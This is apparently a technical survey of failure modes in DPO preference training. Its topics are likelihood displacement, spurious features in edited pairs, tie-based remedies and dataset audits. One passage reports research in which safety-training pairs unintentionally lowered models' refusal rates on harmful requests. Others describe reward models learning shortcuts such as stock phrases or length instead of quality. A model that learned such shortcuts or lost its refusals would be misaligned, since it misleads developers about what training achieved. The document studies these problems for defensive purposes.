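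In *DPO-Shift* (2025), Yang, Jiang and colleagues used a Llama 3 model to compute $g_w^{\top}g_l$, the dot product of the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities, for UltraFeedback's test pairs. It was positive in 71.4% of them, so lowering the rejected response's probability in those pairs also lowers the chosen one's. In some of the dataset's pairs, the two responses are identical or nearly identical. In one pair, both are "Female."

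Researchers disagree about whether a single pair is enough to cause displacement. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that one DPO step raises a response's probability if its actual win rate is higher than the policy predicts. With only one pair in the dataset, the chosen response's probability must therefore rise, and it did when they tested this on a language model. When they took a step on a whole dataset, the probabilities of many chosen responses fell, which they attribute partly to responses having similar meanings. Their theorem does not account for how changing one response's probability affects another's through shared weights.

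### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities add up to one, so when the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, some other response must become more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Unintentional Unalignment*, using single-token answers. After supervised training on the preferred answers, they trained models with DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely.

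A single pair can cause displacement. Razin and colleagues trained for more than one step, while Kim, Bai and colleagues trained for only one, which may explain their different results.

A model stores a vector for every token and scores each possible next token by multiplying its vector with the network's current internal state. DPO moves this state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Imagine vectors with only two entries, the first for negation and the second for emphasis: (2, 1) for "No", (3, 3) for "Never" and (−3, 1) for "Yes". The state then moves in the direction (2, 1) − (3, 3) = (−1, −2). For a small step, the scores change in proportion to these numbers:

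- "No": 2 × (−1) + 1 × (−2) = −4
- "Never": 3 × (−1) + 3 × (−2) = −9
- "Yes": −3 × (−1) + 1 × (−2) = +1

"No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has become more likely relative to both. The chosen word, "No", and the rejected word, "Never", both express negation, so subtracting "Never" from "No" removes most of what made "No" a negative answer.

Displacement is often harmless, as when "Yes" loses probability to "yes". Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic when the probability goes to something much worse than the chosen response, and they found a serious case in safety training.

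They sampled two answers to each of a set of harmful requests from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT. A judge model marked refusals as better than other answers, and PairRM chose the better answer when both or neither were refusals. The models already refused most of the requests, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs.

Training each model with DPO on its own pairs lowered Llama's refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models also refused held-out requests less often. Developers of a safety dataset could easily miss the cause, since every label was reasonable and no pair favored a harmful answer over a refusal.

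### Edit distance or internal similarity

These pairs were sampled. Displacement might affect edited pairs more, because they are similar by design. In *Smaug* (2024), Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues linked displacement to a small edit distance between the chosen and rejected responses. This fits the Moon example, where the two responses share many words after a small change.

Razin and colleagues argue that similarity inside the network is a better predictor. Let $h_{w,k}$ be the network's internal vector just before it writes token $k$ of the chosen response, and $h_{l,k}$ the same for the rejected one. Adding these vectors up over each response gives $H_w=\sum_k h_{w,k}$ and $H_l=\sum_k h_{l,k}$. Their centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

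$$\text{CHES}=H_w^{\top}H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. The score has the same form as the condition for the chosen response's probability to fall, $g_w^{\top}g_l-\|g_w\|^2>0$, but uses internal vectors instead of gradients. It therefore takes much less computation, with one pass over the dataset and no training.

To test it, they ranked UltraFeedback pairs by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a model on each group. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, in every model they tested. At the low end of the ranking, it rose. Neither edit distance nor a comparison of only the final internal vectors predicted which groups would cause displacement.

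Part of CHES's success comes from response length. The internal vectors of different responses nearly always point in broadly similar directions, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. Pairs with high scores often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one, the combination that caused the collapse in Lu and colleagues' length experiment. UltraFeedback consists mostly of separately written responses, so the test is weaker evidence about careful edits, where the two responses share nearly all their text.

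### Discarding similar pairs

For the safety data, Razin and colleagues used a length-adjusted version of CHES and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Training on these raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised the refusal rate less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but keeping more brought the problem back.

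High-scoring pairs tended to contain two refusals or two non-refusals. Training on either kind of pair alone lowered the refusal rate. A developer with similar data could therefore start by keeping only pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer. This filter requires no access to the network's internal vectors.

This filter could remove the pairs that careful editing produces. Two identical responses have a CHES of zero, while unrelated responses of equal length usually score below zero. A carefully edited pair scores close to zero, so the filter would probably remove it among the first.

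In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that filtering loses useful information. They train on the clearly different pairs as usual. For the others, they make small random changes to the model's weights and check whether each change makes the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. They use the results to estimate a good direction for the update and move the weights that way. They report better win rates than existing methods on several model families, including after adjusting for length.

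### Controlling each response in the loss

The DPO loss rewards a wider margin regardless of which response's likelihood changes, so another remedy is to specify what should happen to each response. The simplest way is to add a supervised term for the chosen response, as Pan, Yu and colleagues did when they trained models to reason more briefly. In *Rethinking DPO* (2025), Cho, Oh and colleagues point out that this term can outweigh the DPO term. With $\beta=0.1$ and a weight of 1 on the supervised term, it pushes up the chosen response's likelihood at least ten times as hard as DPO does, and it keeps pushing after DPO's effect has faded. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the margin, but only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model.

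D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' anchored preference optimization compares each response's implicit reward with a fixed point as well as, or instead of, with the other response's. Writing $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the two implicit rewards, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}=\sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

If the rejected response's reward has fallen to −3 while the chosen response's is still 0, DPO's push on the chosen response has dropped to about a tenth of its initial strength, because that push shrinks as the gap between the two rewards grows. APO-zero's push on the chosen response depends only on that response's own reward, so it is still at full strength.

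Training should make the chosen response more likely only if it is better than what the model already writes. If a model usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10 and the pairs compare answers worth 8 and 6, it should become less likely to write either. APO-down lowers the probability of both responses, and lowers that of the rejected one more. It worked best on the UltraFeedback pairs, where models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written about 80% of the chosen responses. It made the model worse on the CLAIR pairs, whose chosen responses were better than Llama's own.

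Cho and colleagues' Bounded-DPO, or BDPO, limits how much the loss can gain from the rejected response. It mixes the policy's probability for that response with the reference model's. With $\rho$ again standing for the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, the margin becomes

$$\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\big(\lambda\,\rho(y_l)+1-\lambda\big)$$

At $\lambda=0.5$, the expression in the second logarithm can't fall below 0.5, however unlikely the rejected response becomes. At $\beta=0.1$, the rejected response can therefore add at most $0.1\times\ln 2\approx0.07$ to the margin, and any further gain has to come from the chosen response. The same bound also limits how much probability the chosen response can lose. The margin starts at zero, and if training never reduces it, $\rho(y_w)$ stays at or above 0.5, so the chosen response loses at most half its probability. This guarantee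 holds for a single pair, but in a large dataset the average loss can fall while some pairs get worse.

IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions. After training on UltraFeedback, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 27.2 on IFEval with BDPO and 25.3 with DPO. A version with 7 billion parameters scored 74.3 with BDPO and 72.7 with DPO. Each result comes from one run on 541 prompts, so differences this small could be due to chance.

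### Newer theory and remedies

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the theory behind DPO, this penalty sums $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,f(\rho(y))$ over every response, with $f(t)=t\log t$. They prove that a penalty covering only the responses in the dataset gives the same DPO loss. The loss therefore doesn't require the policy to stay close to the reference model on other responses.

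This matters because $t\log t$ is smallest at $t=1/e$, or about 0.37. With the narrower penalty, the best policy cuts the probability of every response in the dataset to at most 37% of its original value, as long as some response outside the dataset is at least as good. Such a response nearly always exists when the dataset has only two responses per prompt. A loss can avoid this only if its $f$ is smallest at 1 or above, and even then displacement can still happen.

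Their own loss, SquaredPO, uses $f(t)=(\log t)^2/2$, which is smallest at $t=1$. This replaces $\log\rho$ in the DPO loss with $(\log\rho)/\rho$. To reach a margin of 1 at $\beta=0.1$ by lowering only the rejected response's probability, DPO has to make the response about 22,000 times less likely, while SquaredPO has to cut its probability to about 17% of the original.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on Reddit summaries, once with DPO and once with SquaredPO. Chosen responses lost probability in both cases, but less with SquaredPO. With DPO, 99.6% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in every later one. After one epoch, the two models were about equally good, with DPO slightly ahead. After four, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's only 34.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for SquaredPO.

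In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) shrink the gradient that lowers a rejected response's probability once that probability is already very low, since lowering it further teaches the model little. They compared their method, Gate-DPO, with several others using a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and Anthropic's dialogues. The table gives changes in log-probability.

| Loss | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
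|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

A fall of 11.9 makes a response about 150,000 times less likely. In an 80-token reply, each token becomes about 14% less likely on average. DPO-Shift, the method of Yang and colleagues, multiplies the rejected response's reward by a number below 1. They report that this largely fixes displacement in larger models but reduces the margin. It hardly helped here. The best value for that number may depend on the model and the data.

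DPO and DPO-Shift produced the widest gaps between chosen and rejected responses, but they also lowered the log-probabilities of chosen and unrelated responses the most. A wide margin therefore doesn't rule out displacement. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about preference accuracy, which measures only whether the chosen response became more likely relative to the rejected one. Developers also have to track the chosen response's log-probability.

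Except for the anchored losses, researchers tested these remedies mainly on separately written responses, so it is unclear how well the others work on edited pairs. APO-zero has the most direct support for pairs in which the edited response is clearly better than what the model writes. If the model rarely writes anything like the edited responses, it is also sensible to train on them first, as Berger and colleagues did.

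## Whether edited pairs teach the intended distinction

Even when a loss keeps the edited response probable, the model can widen the margin by learning the wrong difference between the two responses. Suppose an editor corrects one factual error in each of 10,000 answers and, out of habit, opens most of the corrected answers with "It is worth noting that". The editor wants to teach accuracy, but the phrase predicts the label almost as well and is far easier to learn. A closing caveat or a tidier layout can have the same effect. When the editor instead makes rejected answers by damaging good ones, the rejected answers carry the traces of editing, such as a clumsy join where the editor deleted a step.

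Many incidental differences between separately sampled answers cancel out over a whole dataset, because they appear in both preferred and rejected answers. But if an editor only ever improves answers, the editor's habits are added only to the preferred ones.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, tested whether a reward model would learn to favor a phrase inserted into its training data. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to a random tenth of the chosen responses in a dataset of 700,000 pairs and trained a reward model on it. Then they sampled 8 or 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, added the phrase to some of them at random, and had the reward model pick the best. The phrase influenced its choices more than those of a reward model trained with their remedy, which adds responses from other prompts to the training data.

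### How a trace gains weight

Moya and colleagues analyze this for a simplified policy whose log-probability is a weighted sum of features. They assume that people's preferences stay the same when only the spurious features change.

Call a pair's margin $z$. While margins are small, the DPO loss is close to

$$-\log\sigma(z)\approx\log 2-\frac{z}{2}+\frac{z^2}{8}$$

which is lowest at $z=2$. Training then amounts to least-squares regression, which looks for the weights that bring every margin as close to 2 as possible. Let $\mu$ be the average difference in features between chosen and rejected responses, and let $\Sigma$ be the matrix of average products of the entries of that difference. The best weights satisfy

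$$\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

(Subtracting the averages before multiplying would turn $\Sigma$ into the covariance matrix. Moya and colleagues leave them in because the formula comes out simpler.)

With one intended feature $c$ and one spurious feature $s$, the weight on the spurious feature, in units of $2/\beta$, is

$$\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s-\Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\,\Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

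This can differ from zero for two reasons. The first is mean bias, where the feature is more common on one side, so $\mu_s$ isn't zero. The second is correlation, where the spurious difference varies with the quality difference, so $\Sigma_{cs}$ isn't zero. Correlation shifts some of the weight that belongs to quality onto the spurious feature, even if that feature is equally common on both sides. The two effects can cancel only by coincidence.

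Suppose edits raise quality by 0.5 or 1.5 points, equally often, and the dataset also contains a marker, such as the stock phrase. The weights depend on where the marker falls:

| Position of the marker | Weight on quality | Weight on the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the edited, chosen response | 0 | 1 |
| On either side equally often, regardless of quality | 0.8 | 0 |
| Chosen side of the large improvements, rejected side of the small ones | 1 | −0.5 |

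If the marker is always on the chosen response, the average differences are 1 for both features, $\Sigma_{cc}=(0.5^2+1.5^2)/2=1.25$, and $\Sigma_{cs}=\Sigma_{ss}=1$. Quality then gets no weight, although every edit improved it. The marker differs by 1 in every pair, so weighting it alone gives all pairs the same margin, while weighting quality alone would give unequal margins because some edits improve it three times as much as others.

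Checking that a marker is equally common in chosen and rejected responses is not enough, because the model can still learn to avoid it. This happens when the marker appears in the chosen response if the improvement is large and in the rejected response if it is small. Penalizing the marker by 0.5 then evens out the margins, to $1.5-0.5=1$ for a large improvement and $0.5+0.5=1$ for a small one.

These weights are approximate because the formula assumes margins well below 1, while its solution for the constant marker gives every pair a margin of 2. With the full DPO loss, the weights on this dataset keep growing, because a larger margin always lowers the loss. Under gradient descent, the marker's weight approaches twice the weight on quality. Quality then has some effect, but one marker still counts as much as two points of quality, which is more than the largest edit in the dataset added.

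To explain why more pairs of the same kind don't help, Moya and colleagues split the model's error in use into two parts. One comes from the finite sample and shrinks as the dataset grows. The other comes from weights that suit the training data but not the responses the model is later given, and it stays the same however many such pairs a developer collects.

The second part does no harm as long as answers with the marker are still the better ones. With edited pairs, that can change as soon as the model writes its own text. The marker and the correction appeared together only because the same editor added both, and a model can write "It is worth noting that" without correcting anything.

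The pattern also appeared in a small neural network that received the features only after Moya and colleagues had mixed them together with a random nonlinear function. When the spurious features favored the worse response, the trained network ranked only about 25% of pairs correctly, and larger training sets did not change this.

### Adding ties

The remedy that Moya and colleagues propose is to add ties, with their random labels, to the ordinary DPO data.

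Randomly labeling pairs of equally good responses, where only one has the marker, teaches the model not to favor the marker. Suppose the policy favors the response with the marker by a margin of 2. If the label agrees, the pair has a weight of only 0.12 and training barely strengthens the preference, but if the label disagrees, the weight is 0.88 and training weakens it much more. On average, the preference shrinks until the margin is zero. This doesn't change how much the policy favors quality, because the two responses are equally good.

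The table shows the effect of adding ties whose responses differ by one marker to the dataset in which every edit inserted a marker. The last column gives the loss of quality that one marker would offset for the model.

| Ties as a share of all pairs | Weight on quality | Weight on the marker | Value of a marker, in quality points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | Unlimited |
| 10% | 0.29 | 0.64 | 2.25 |
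| 30% | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Quality gains weight even though the ties contain no information about it, because once the marker can't explain every label, the regression puts weight on quality to fit the rest. Ties with a larger spurious difference work better. When half the pairs are ties, using ties that differ by two markers instead of one would cut the marker's weight to 0.05.

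The full loss handles ties better than the approximation does. Quality alone can rank all the edited pairs correctly, so with unlimited training the weight on quality keeps growing while the weight on the marker shrinks to zero.

In their hotel experiment, Moya and colleagues made ties by pairing hotels of nearly equal quality whose irrelevant details differed as much as possible. Adding these ties raised accuracy from 64.2% to 86.7% when the correlation between those details and quality was reversed, and from 74.0% to 82.9% when it was weakened. Accuracy on pairs like those in training didn't fall. In the small neural network, making ties a quarter of the data raised accuracy from about 25% to 70% when the correlation was reversed.

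### Picking the ties that matter

Training on a tie has no effect if the policy already gives both responses the same reward, so in October 2026 Moya and colleagues proposed selective tie learning. A developer first trains a model without ties, then computes its margin, the difference in reward between the two responses, for every candidate tie and keeps the ties with the largest margins in either direction. This only requires running the trained policy and the reference model on the candidates. A version that needs more compute uses gradients to estimate how much each tie would reduce reliance on spurious features, and it usually did about as well.

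Their ties are edited pairs. In a new version of the hotel task, they replaced seven irrelevant fields in the better hotel's profile with those of another hotel. In a second task, they inserted small blue diamond emojis into real pairs of safe and unsafe answers, usually putting more in the safe, chosen answer. Each tie paired the safe answer with its emojis and the same answer without them.

The table shows accuracy after reversing the correlations. Each model trained on 5,000 ordinary pairs plus ties from a pool of 2,000.

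| Task and model | No ties | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Llama with 1 billion parameters | 30.5 | 74.6 | 92.1 | 95.3 |
| Hotels, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters | 12.7 | 27.2 | 62.6 | about 82 |
| Emojis, the Llama model | – | 59.3 | 68.4 | 75.5 |
| Emojis, the Qwen3 model | – | 63.4 | 71.1 | about 80 |

The Llama results are averages over three random seeds, but the Qwen3 results come from only one.

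A model could do well on this test by learning the opposite shortcut, such as penalizing new hotels. Moya and colleagues therefore also tested pairs in which the irrelevant fields carried no information. On these, the Llama model's accuracy was 73.4% without ties, 85.7% with 500 random ties and 92.9% with 500 selected ones, so with ties it did rely less on the irrelevant fields.

Ties can lower accuracy where the shortcut still works. With all the ties, the Llama model's accuracy on emoji pairs like those in training fell from 96.1% to 92.6%. This drop is reasonable because the number of emojis helped predict the label in those pairs.

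Developers who discover a shortcut after training can train the model a little more with ties or retrain it from the original checkpoint. Continuing training worked better when there were only 100 ties. With the full pool it worked worse, and the continued hotel model reached 80.2% accuracy under reversed correlations, compared with 95.3% for a retrained one. The continued model also separated tied responses at least as strongly as before, even though its accuracy had improved. Retraining is therefore the safer choice for developers with many ties.

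### Borrowing responses from other prompts

To make ties by changing the spurious feature, someone has to know what that feature is. Liu and colleagues avoid this by mixing responses from different prompts. Their method, also called RRM (for robust reward model), takes a prompt with its own two responses and borrows the four responses of two other prompts. It then labels new pairs by simple rules:

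- If one response belongs to the prompt and the other is borrowed, the one that belongs is chosen.
- If both are borrowed, the pair is a tie.

This yields eight new pairs with a preferred response and six ties for every original pair. Suppose a stock phrase appears in 10% of chosen responses and in no rejected ones. In the eight new pairs, half of the winners were originally chosen and half originally rejected, so 5% of the winners contain the phrase, as do 5% of the losers. Across these eight pairs and the original one, the phrase is only about 1.1 percentage points more common among winners than losers, down from 10. The same arithmetic applies to any habit unrelated to the prompt, even one nobody has noticed.

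Liu and colleagues score a random half of the new pairs with an ordinary reward model and keep only those where its predicted preference is off by at least 0.2. This favors pairs in which the reward model overrates a borrowed response, perhaps because the response contains the phrase. The final dataset had 2.4 million pairs.

The reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that habits unrelated to the prompt matter less in mathematics and code. That would explain why reasoning accuracy might not improve, but it is a weaker explanation for the drop.

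Each reward model then labelled a policy's own samples for DPO. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 52.5% with RRM and 33.5% with the ordinary reward model. Without length control, the win rates were much closer, at 43.3% with RRM and 41.1% with the ordinary model, and answers were 29% shorter with RRM. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from removing the effect of length, a familiar spurious feature. ODIN, which separates only length from quality, reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.3%.

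The borrowed ties contributed little. Without them, the length-controlled win rate was 51.7%. Most of the benefit came from pairs in which a response that fits the prompt beats one that doesn't.

Moya and colleagues point out that their theory doesn't cover RRM's ties. Two borrowed responses usually differ in substance as well as style, so a tie between them also affects the weights on intended features. For example, a correct proof and a flawed one are equally useless when the prompt asks for a soup recipe. A reward model has to learn that correctness doesn't matter between these two responses to this prompt, without learning to ignore it for other prompts.

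### Editing one quality at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to edited pairs. Its method, Crome, first asks a language model which qualities matter for a given question, such as accuracy or clarity. The model then rewrites an answer to improve or damage one of these qualities while changing as little else as possible. Crome pairs each rewrite with the original answer and labels the better of the two as preferred.

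Using the editing model to improve some answers and damage others keeps some of its habits from predicting the label. If the model uses a certain phrase in everything it rewrites, the phrase appears in the chosen response when the edit improves an answer and in the rejected response when the edit damages one. Only habits specific to improving or to damaging answers still predict the label.

Crome uses ties to address unintended changes made during editing. It takes an original or edited pair, replaces the question with an unrelated one and labels the responses as equal. Suppose the editor made an explanation of the Moon's phases clearer but also longer. Crome then pairs both versions with a question about packing for a holiday. Neither answers it, so the reward model is trained to give them the same score and not to reward the added length or anything else that changed along with clarity.

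Srivastava and colleagues made their edits with Gemini 2.0 Flash, kept the pairs that an ordinary reward model ranked incorrectly or with low confidence, and trained on these together with UltraFeedback. The table shows accuracy for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that compares two responses directly. reWordBench contains RewardBench examples modified in ways that shouldn't change the right answer, such as by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text.

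| Training | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |

Crome showed no advantage on the held-out UltraFeedback pairs, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to use it. Most of its advantage on RewardBench was in safety and reasoning. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its advantage over RRM was smaller, at 1.1 points, and it did worse than RRM on difficult chat.

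Srivastava and colleagues also had Crome and the ordinary reward model each select the best of 32 responses to each prompt. GPT-4 rated Crome's selection better for 45% of prompts, the ordinary model's better for 22%, and the two equal for the rest.

Some of Crome's advantage comes from the editor's ability. With Gemma-3-27B as the editor instead of Gemini, accuracy was 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench. Crome still beat RRM, but it kept only about half of its lead on RewardBench and 40% on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining gain as evidence that the method does more than pass on the editor's knowledge. That seems right, though a developer with a weaker editor should expect a smaller gain.

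The most useful comparison for makers of edited pairs is between Crome with and without ties. Srivastava and colleagues tried several kinds of ties, and every kind gave a more robust reward model than the edited pairs alone. Ties with an unrelated question gave the best average on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties used rejected answers that a model had rewritten to match the chosen answer's content while keeping their own style.

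### Who decides that two responses are equal

Labeling a tie requires accurate judgment, and anyone who can tell that two responses are exactly equal can presumably also tell which of two unequal ones is better. Moya and colleagues reply that near-ties, like the hotels in their first experiment, are good enough, because a small difference in quality matters little if the spurious difference is much larger.

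In experiments reported in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that models did worse when their training data included near-ties, which are pairs of responses of almost equal quality. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them against a human translation. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a near-tie. Adding the near-ties, which made up half the combined data, lowered translation quality at almost every distance from the reference model. Near-ties also made summaries worse. Developers usually discard such pairs, as Meta did for Llama 3.

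In both tasks, the near-ties kept the trained policy closer to the reference model. If people prefer one response over another with probability $\gamma$, its ideal margin over the other is $\log(\gamma/(1-\gamma))$, which is zero at $\gamma=0.5$. The best policy therefore keeps the reference model's probability ratio between two equally good responses. This is useful if a stock phrase would otherwise change the ratio, but it hinders a policy that still has a lot to learn.

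The two sets of results are compatible because the experiments differ. Chen and colleagues didn't choose their near-ties to differ only in spurious features. One translation may have been more fluent and the other more faithful, so making the policy indifferent between them would then also affect intended features. They labelled the slightly higher-scoring translation as chosen instead of labelling at random, so any bias in the scores stayed in the labels. They also tested translations with the same automatic score used to build the pairs. Such a test doesn't penalize a shortcut that raises the score, whereas Moya and colleagues deliberately tested their models where the shortcut failed.

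Chen and colleagues also propose labeling ties as ties and changing the loss. In one version of the loss, the predicted chance that the chosen response wins is $\sigma(z-\log 3)$. When the margin $z$ is zero, each response has a 25% chance of winning, and the chance of a tie is 50%. A clear pair at that margin has a weight of 0.75, compared with 0.5 in DPO, which may offset the pull of the ties. With this loss, near-ties no longer lowered performance. In the version of the paper published in 2025, they also report improvements over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning.

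Neither random labels nor a new loss can correct a judge who is wrong about which answers are equal. Suppose the judge likes the marker and considers a marked answer equal to an unmarked one that is 0.25 points better. In the example where half the data are ties, the weights become 0.61 on quality and 0.27 on the marker. In the model, a marker then counts as much as 0.45 quality points, compared with 0.25 when the ties are genuine. Adding more of the judge's ties can't bring that figure below the judge's own 0.25.

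An imperfect judge can still be useful. If quick raters labelled the original pairs, adding a smaller number of pairs that careful raters judged to be ties can reduce the model's reliance on whatever fooled the quick raters. These ties can't make the model less biased than the careful raters.

### Changes nobody listed

Ties reduce a feature's weight only if the two responses differ in that feature. In the hotel and emoji tasks, the researchers had planted the spurious features, so they knew what to vary. An editor's habits are harder to list in advance. For example, when GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number of Paris restaurants, it also added a remark about the city's food, which researchers would be unlikely to anticipate as a feature to control.

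Moya and colleagues suggest three ways to make ties, depending on what the developer knows. If the developer knows the feature, they can change it directly. If they only suspect certain features, such as formatting or wording, an editor can vary those while preserving the content. If they don't suspect any particular feature, responses from other prompts can cover many features at once, although the paper's theory no longer applies.

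Changing the style of an answer can change its substance. Turning a paragraph into bullet points, for instance, may remove the word that explained why one step follows from another. Srivastava and colleagues raise this problem with paraphrases and prefer to keep the text unchanged and change the question. They also acknowledge that language models can't reliably change one quality without changing some spurious features too.

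The theory behind Crome doesn't cover this problem, because it assumes that edits are perfect and that improving an answer never changes its spurious features. An editor who makes an explanation clearer and therefore longer violates that assumption. The evidence that Crome works despite such edits comes from its experiments, particularly the comparison with and without ties.

For ordinary edited pairs, paraphrases are probably still worth trying. A developer can ask the same editor to paraphrase some good answers without improving them, then pair each paraphrase with its original and choose the preferred answer at random. The editor's usual phrases would then appear in pairs where they don't predict the preference, and the developer wouldn't have to identify those phrases first. The paraphrased ties in Crome are similar, and adding them to its edited pairs helped. A person should check a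 sample, because an editor with strong habits may also improve or damage the answers.

### Planted shortcuts and real ones

The strongest results for tie training come from small models and artificial shortcuts. Moya and colleagues argue that a test of the mechanism has to control both quality and style, because the two are so entangled in real preference data that nobody knows the right answer when they conflict. They leave trials on natural data to future work.

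RRM and Crome provide some of that evidence, since both started from real preference datasets. But they train separate reward models, and their ties differ from those in the theory. Ties made a difference in Crome but had little effect in RRM. This may be because RRM's other new pairs already balance most habits between chosen and rejected responses, while Crome's edits leave more imbalance for the ties to correct.

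The evidence for DPO on edited pairs is therefore indirect. The emoji experiment comes closest to a direct test, because its ties are real answers with a small edit and the policy trains on them with the ordinary loss. But an emoji is easy to remove without changing the rest of the answer. A habit such as adding caveats is harder to separate from quality, because some caveats make an answer more accurate.

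## Checking the pairs and the trained reward

Before training, a developer who notices a habit such as adding caveats can still correct the pairs. The easiest check is to count how often each feature of length, formatting and tone appears in chosen and rejected responses. Features that both responses in a pair share cancel out, so the useful figure is how often the response with the feature was chosen in pairs where only one response had it.

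In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a widely used training set for reward models. When only one response contained a list, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon the figure was only 54.4%, but reward models trained on Skywork favored jargon much more than people did.

The same count should cover authors, even if nobody labeled the pairs by author. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor text from the language model they were built on, so developers who label pairs with a reward model may favor one author without intending to.

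Datasets also differ in what a model can learn from them. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which introduces a toolkit for measuring such traits, found that the two responses differed in their use of bold and italics in 60% of pairs from a public chatbot arena, but in only 2% of pairs from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and contested topics.

Counting only works for features that someone thought to list. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looks for the others automatically. The method converts each response in a pair into a list of numbers that encode its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A small network represents each difference with about 4 of 32 learned features, which a language model names after reading examples. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen, adjusting for length.

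In one of the seven datasets Movva and colleagues studied, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. Hostility to the topic is an unlikely explanation, since most of the raters were centrist or left-leaning. Still, a reward model could learn to penalize sustainability where it matters. In votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered the chance by 31 points, often because voters preferred responses that answered toxic requests. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which this feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the result scored 46.2% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, compared with 8.9% before the change and 25% for guessing.

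### Predicting the label without the prompt

A developer can also train a small classifier to pick the chosen response from the two texts alone. The order of the responses should be random, and no prompt should appear in both the training and test sets. If a classifier given only length, punctuation and opening words is right 80% of the time, the language model trained on the pairs can use the same cues.

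A classifier that reads the full responses will usually do better than chance, which isn't necessarily a problem. When Movva and colleagues added the prompt to their predictor's input, its predictions didn't improve. They suspect that responses often reveal the request, for example by opening with a mention of a trip to Rome for under $1,000. Rudeness and many factual errors are also visible without the prompt. Movva and colleagues had removed questions with objectively correct answers, so the result may not hold for mathematics or code.

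A high score is therefore a reason to find out which features the classifier uses. A score near 50% is only mildly reassuring, because a larger network may find a pattern that the small classifier missed.

### Reading a sample of edits

For edited pairs, software can highlight every difference between the two versions so a person can check for unintended changes. If 5% of edits contain an unintended change, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those edits. If only 1% do, the developer has to read about 300 for the same chance.

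Simple rules can remove the worst edits first. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) keeps an edited response only if its token overlap with the original is at least 55%, or 85% for mathematics and 75% for code. Edits to mathematics and code must also keep every number. These rules can't guarantee that the meaning is unchanged, since an edit that deletes the word "not" would pass all of them.

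### Why reading pairs can't clear a dataset

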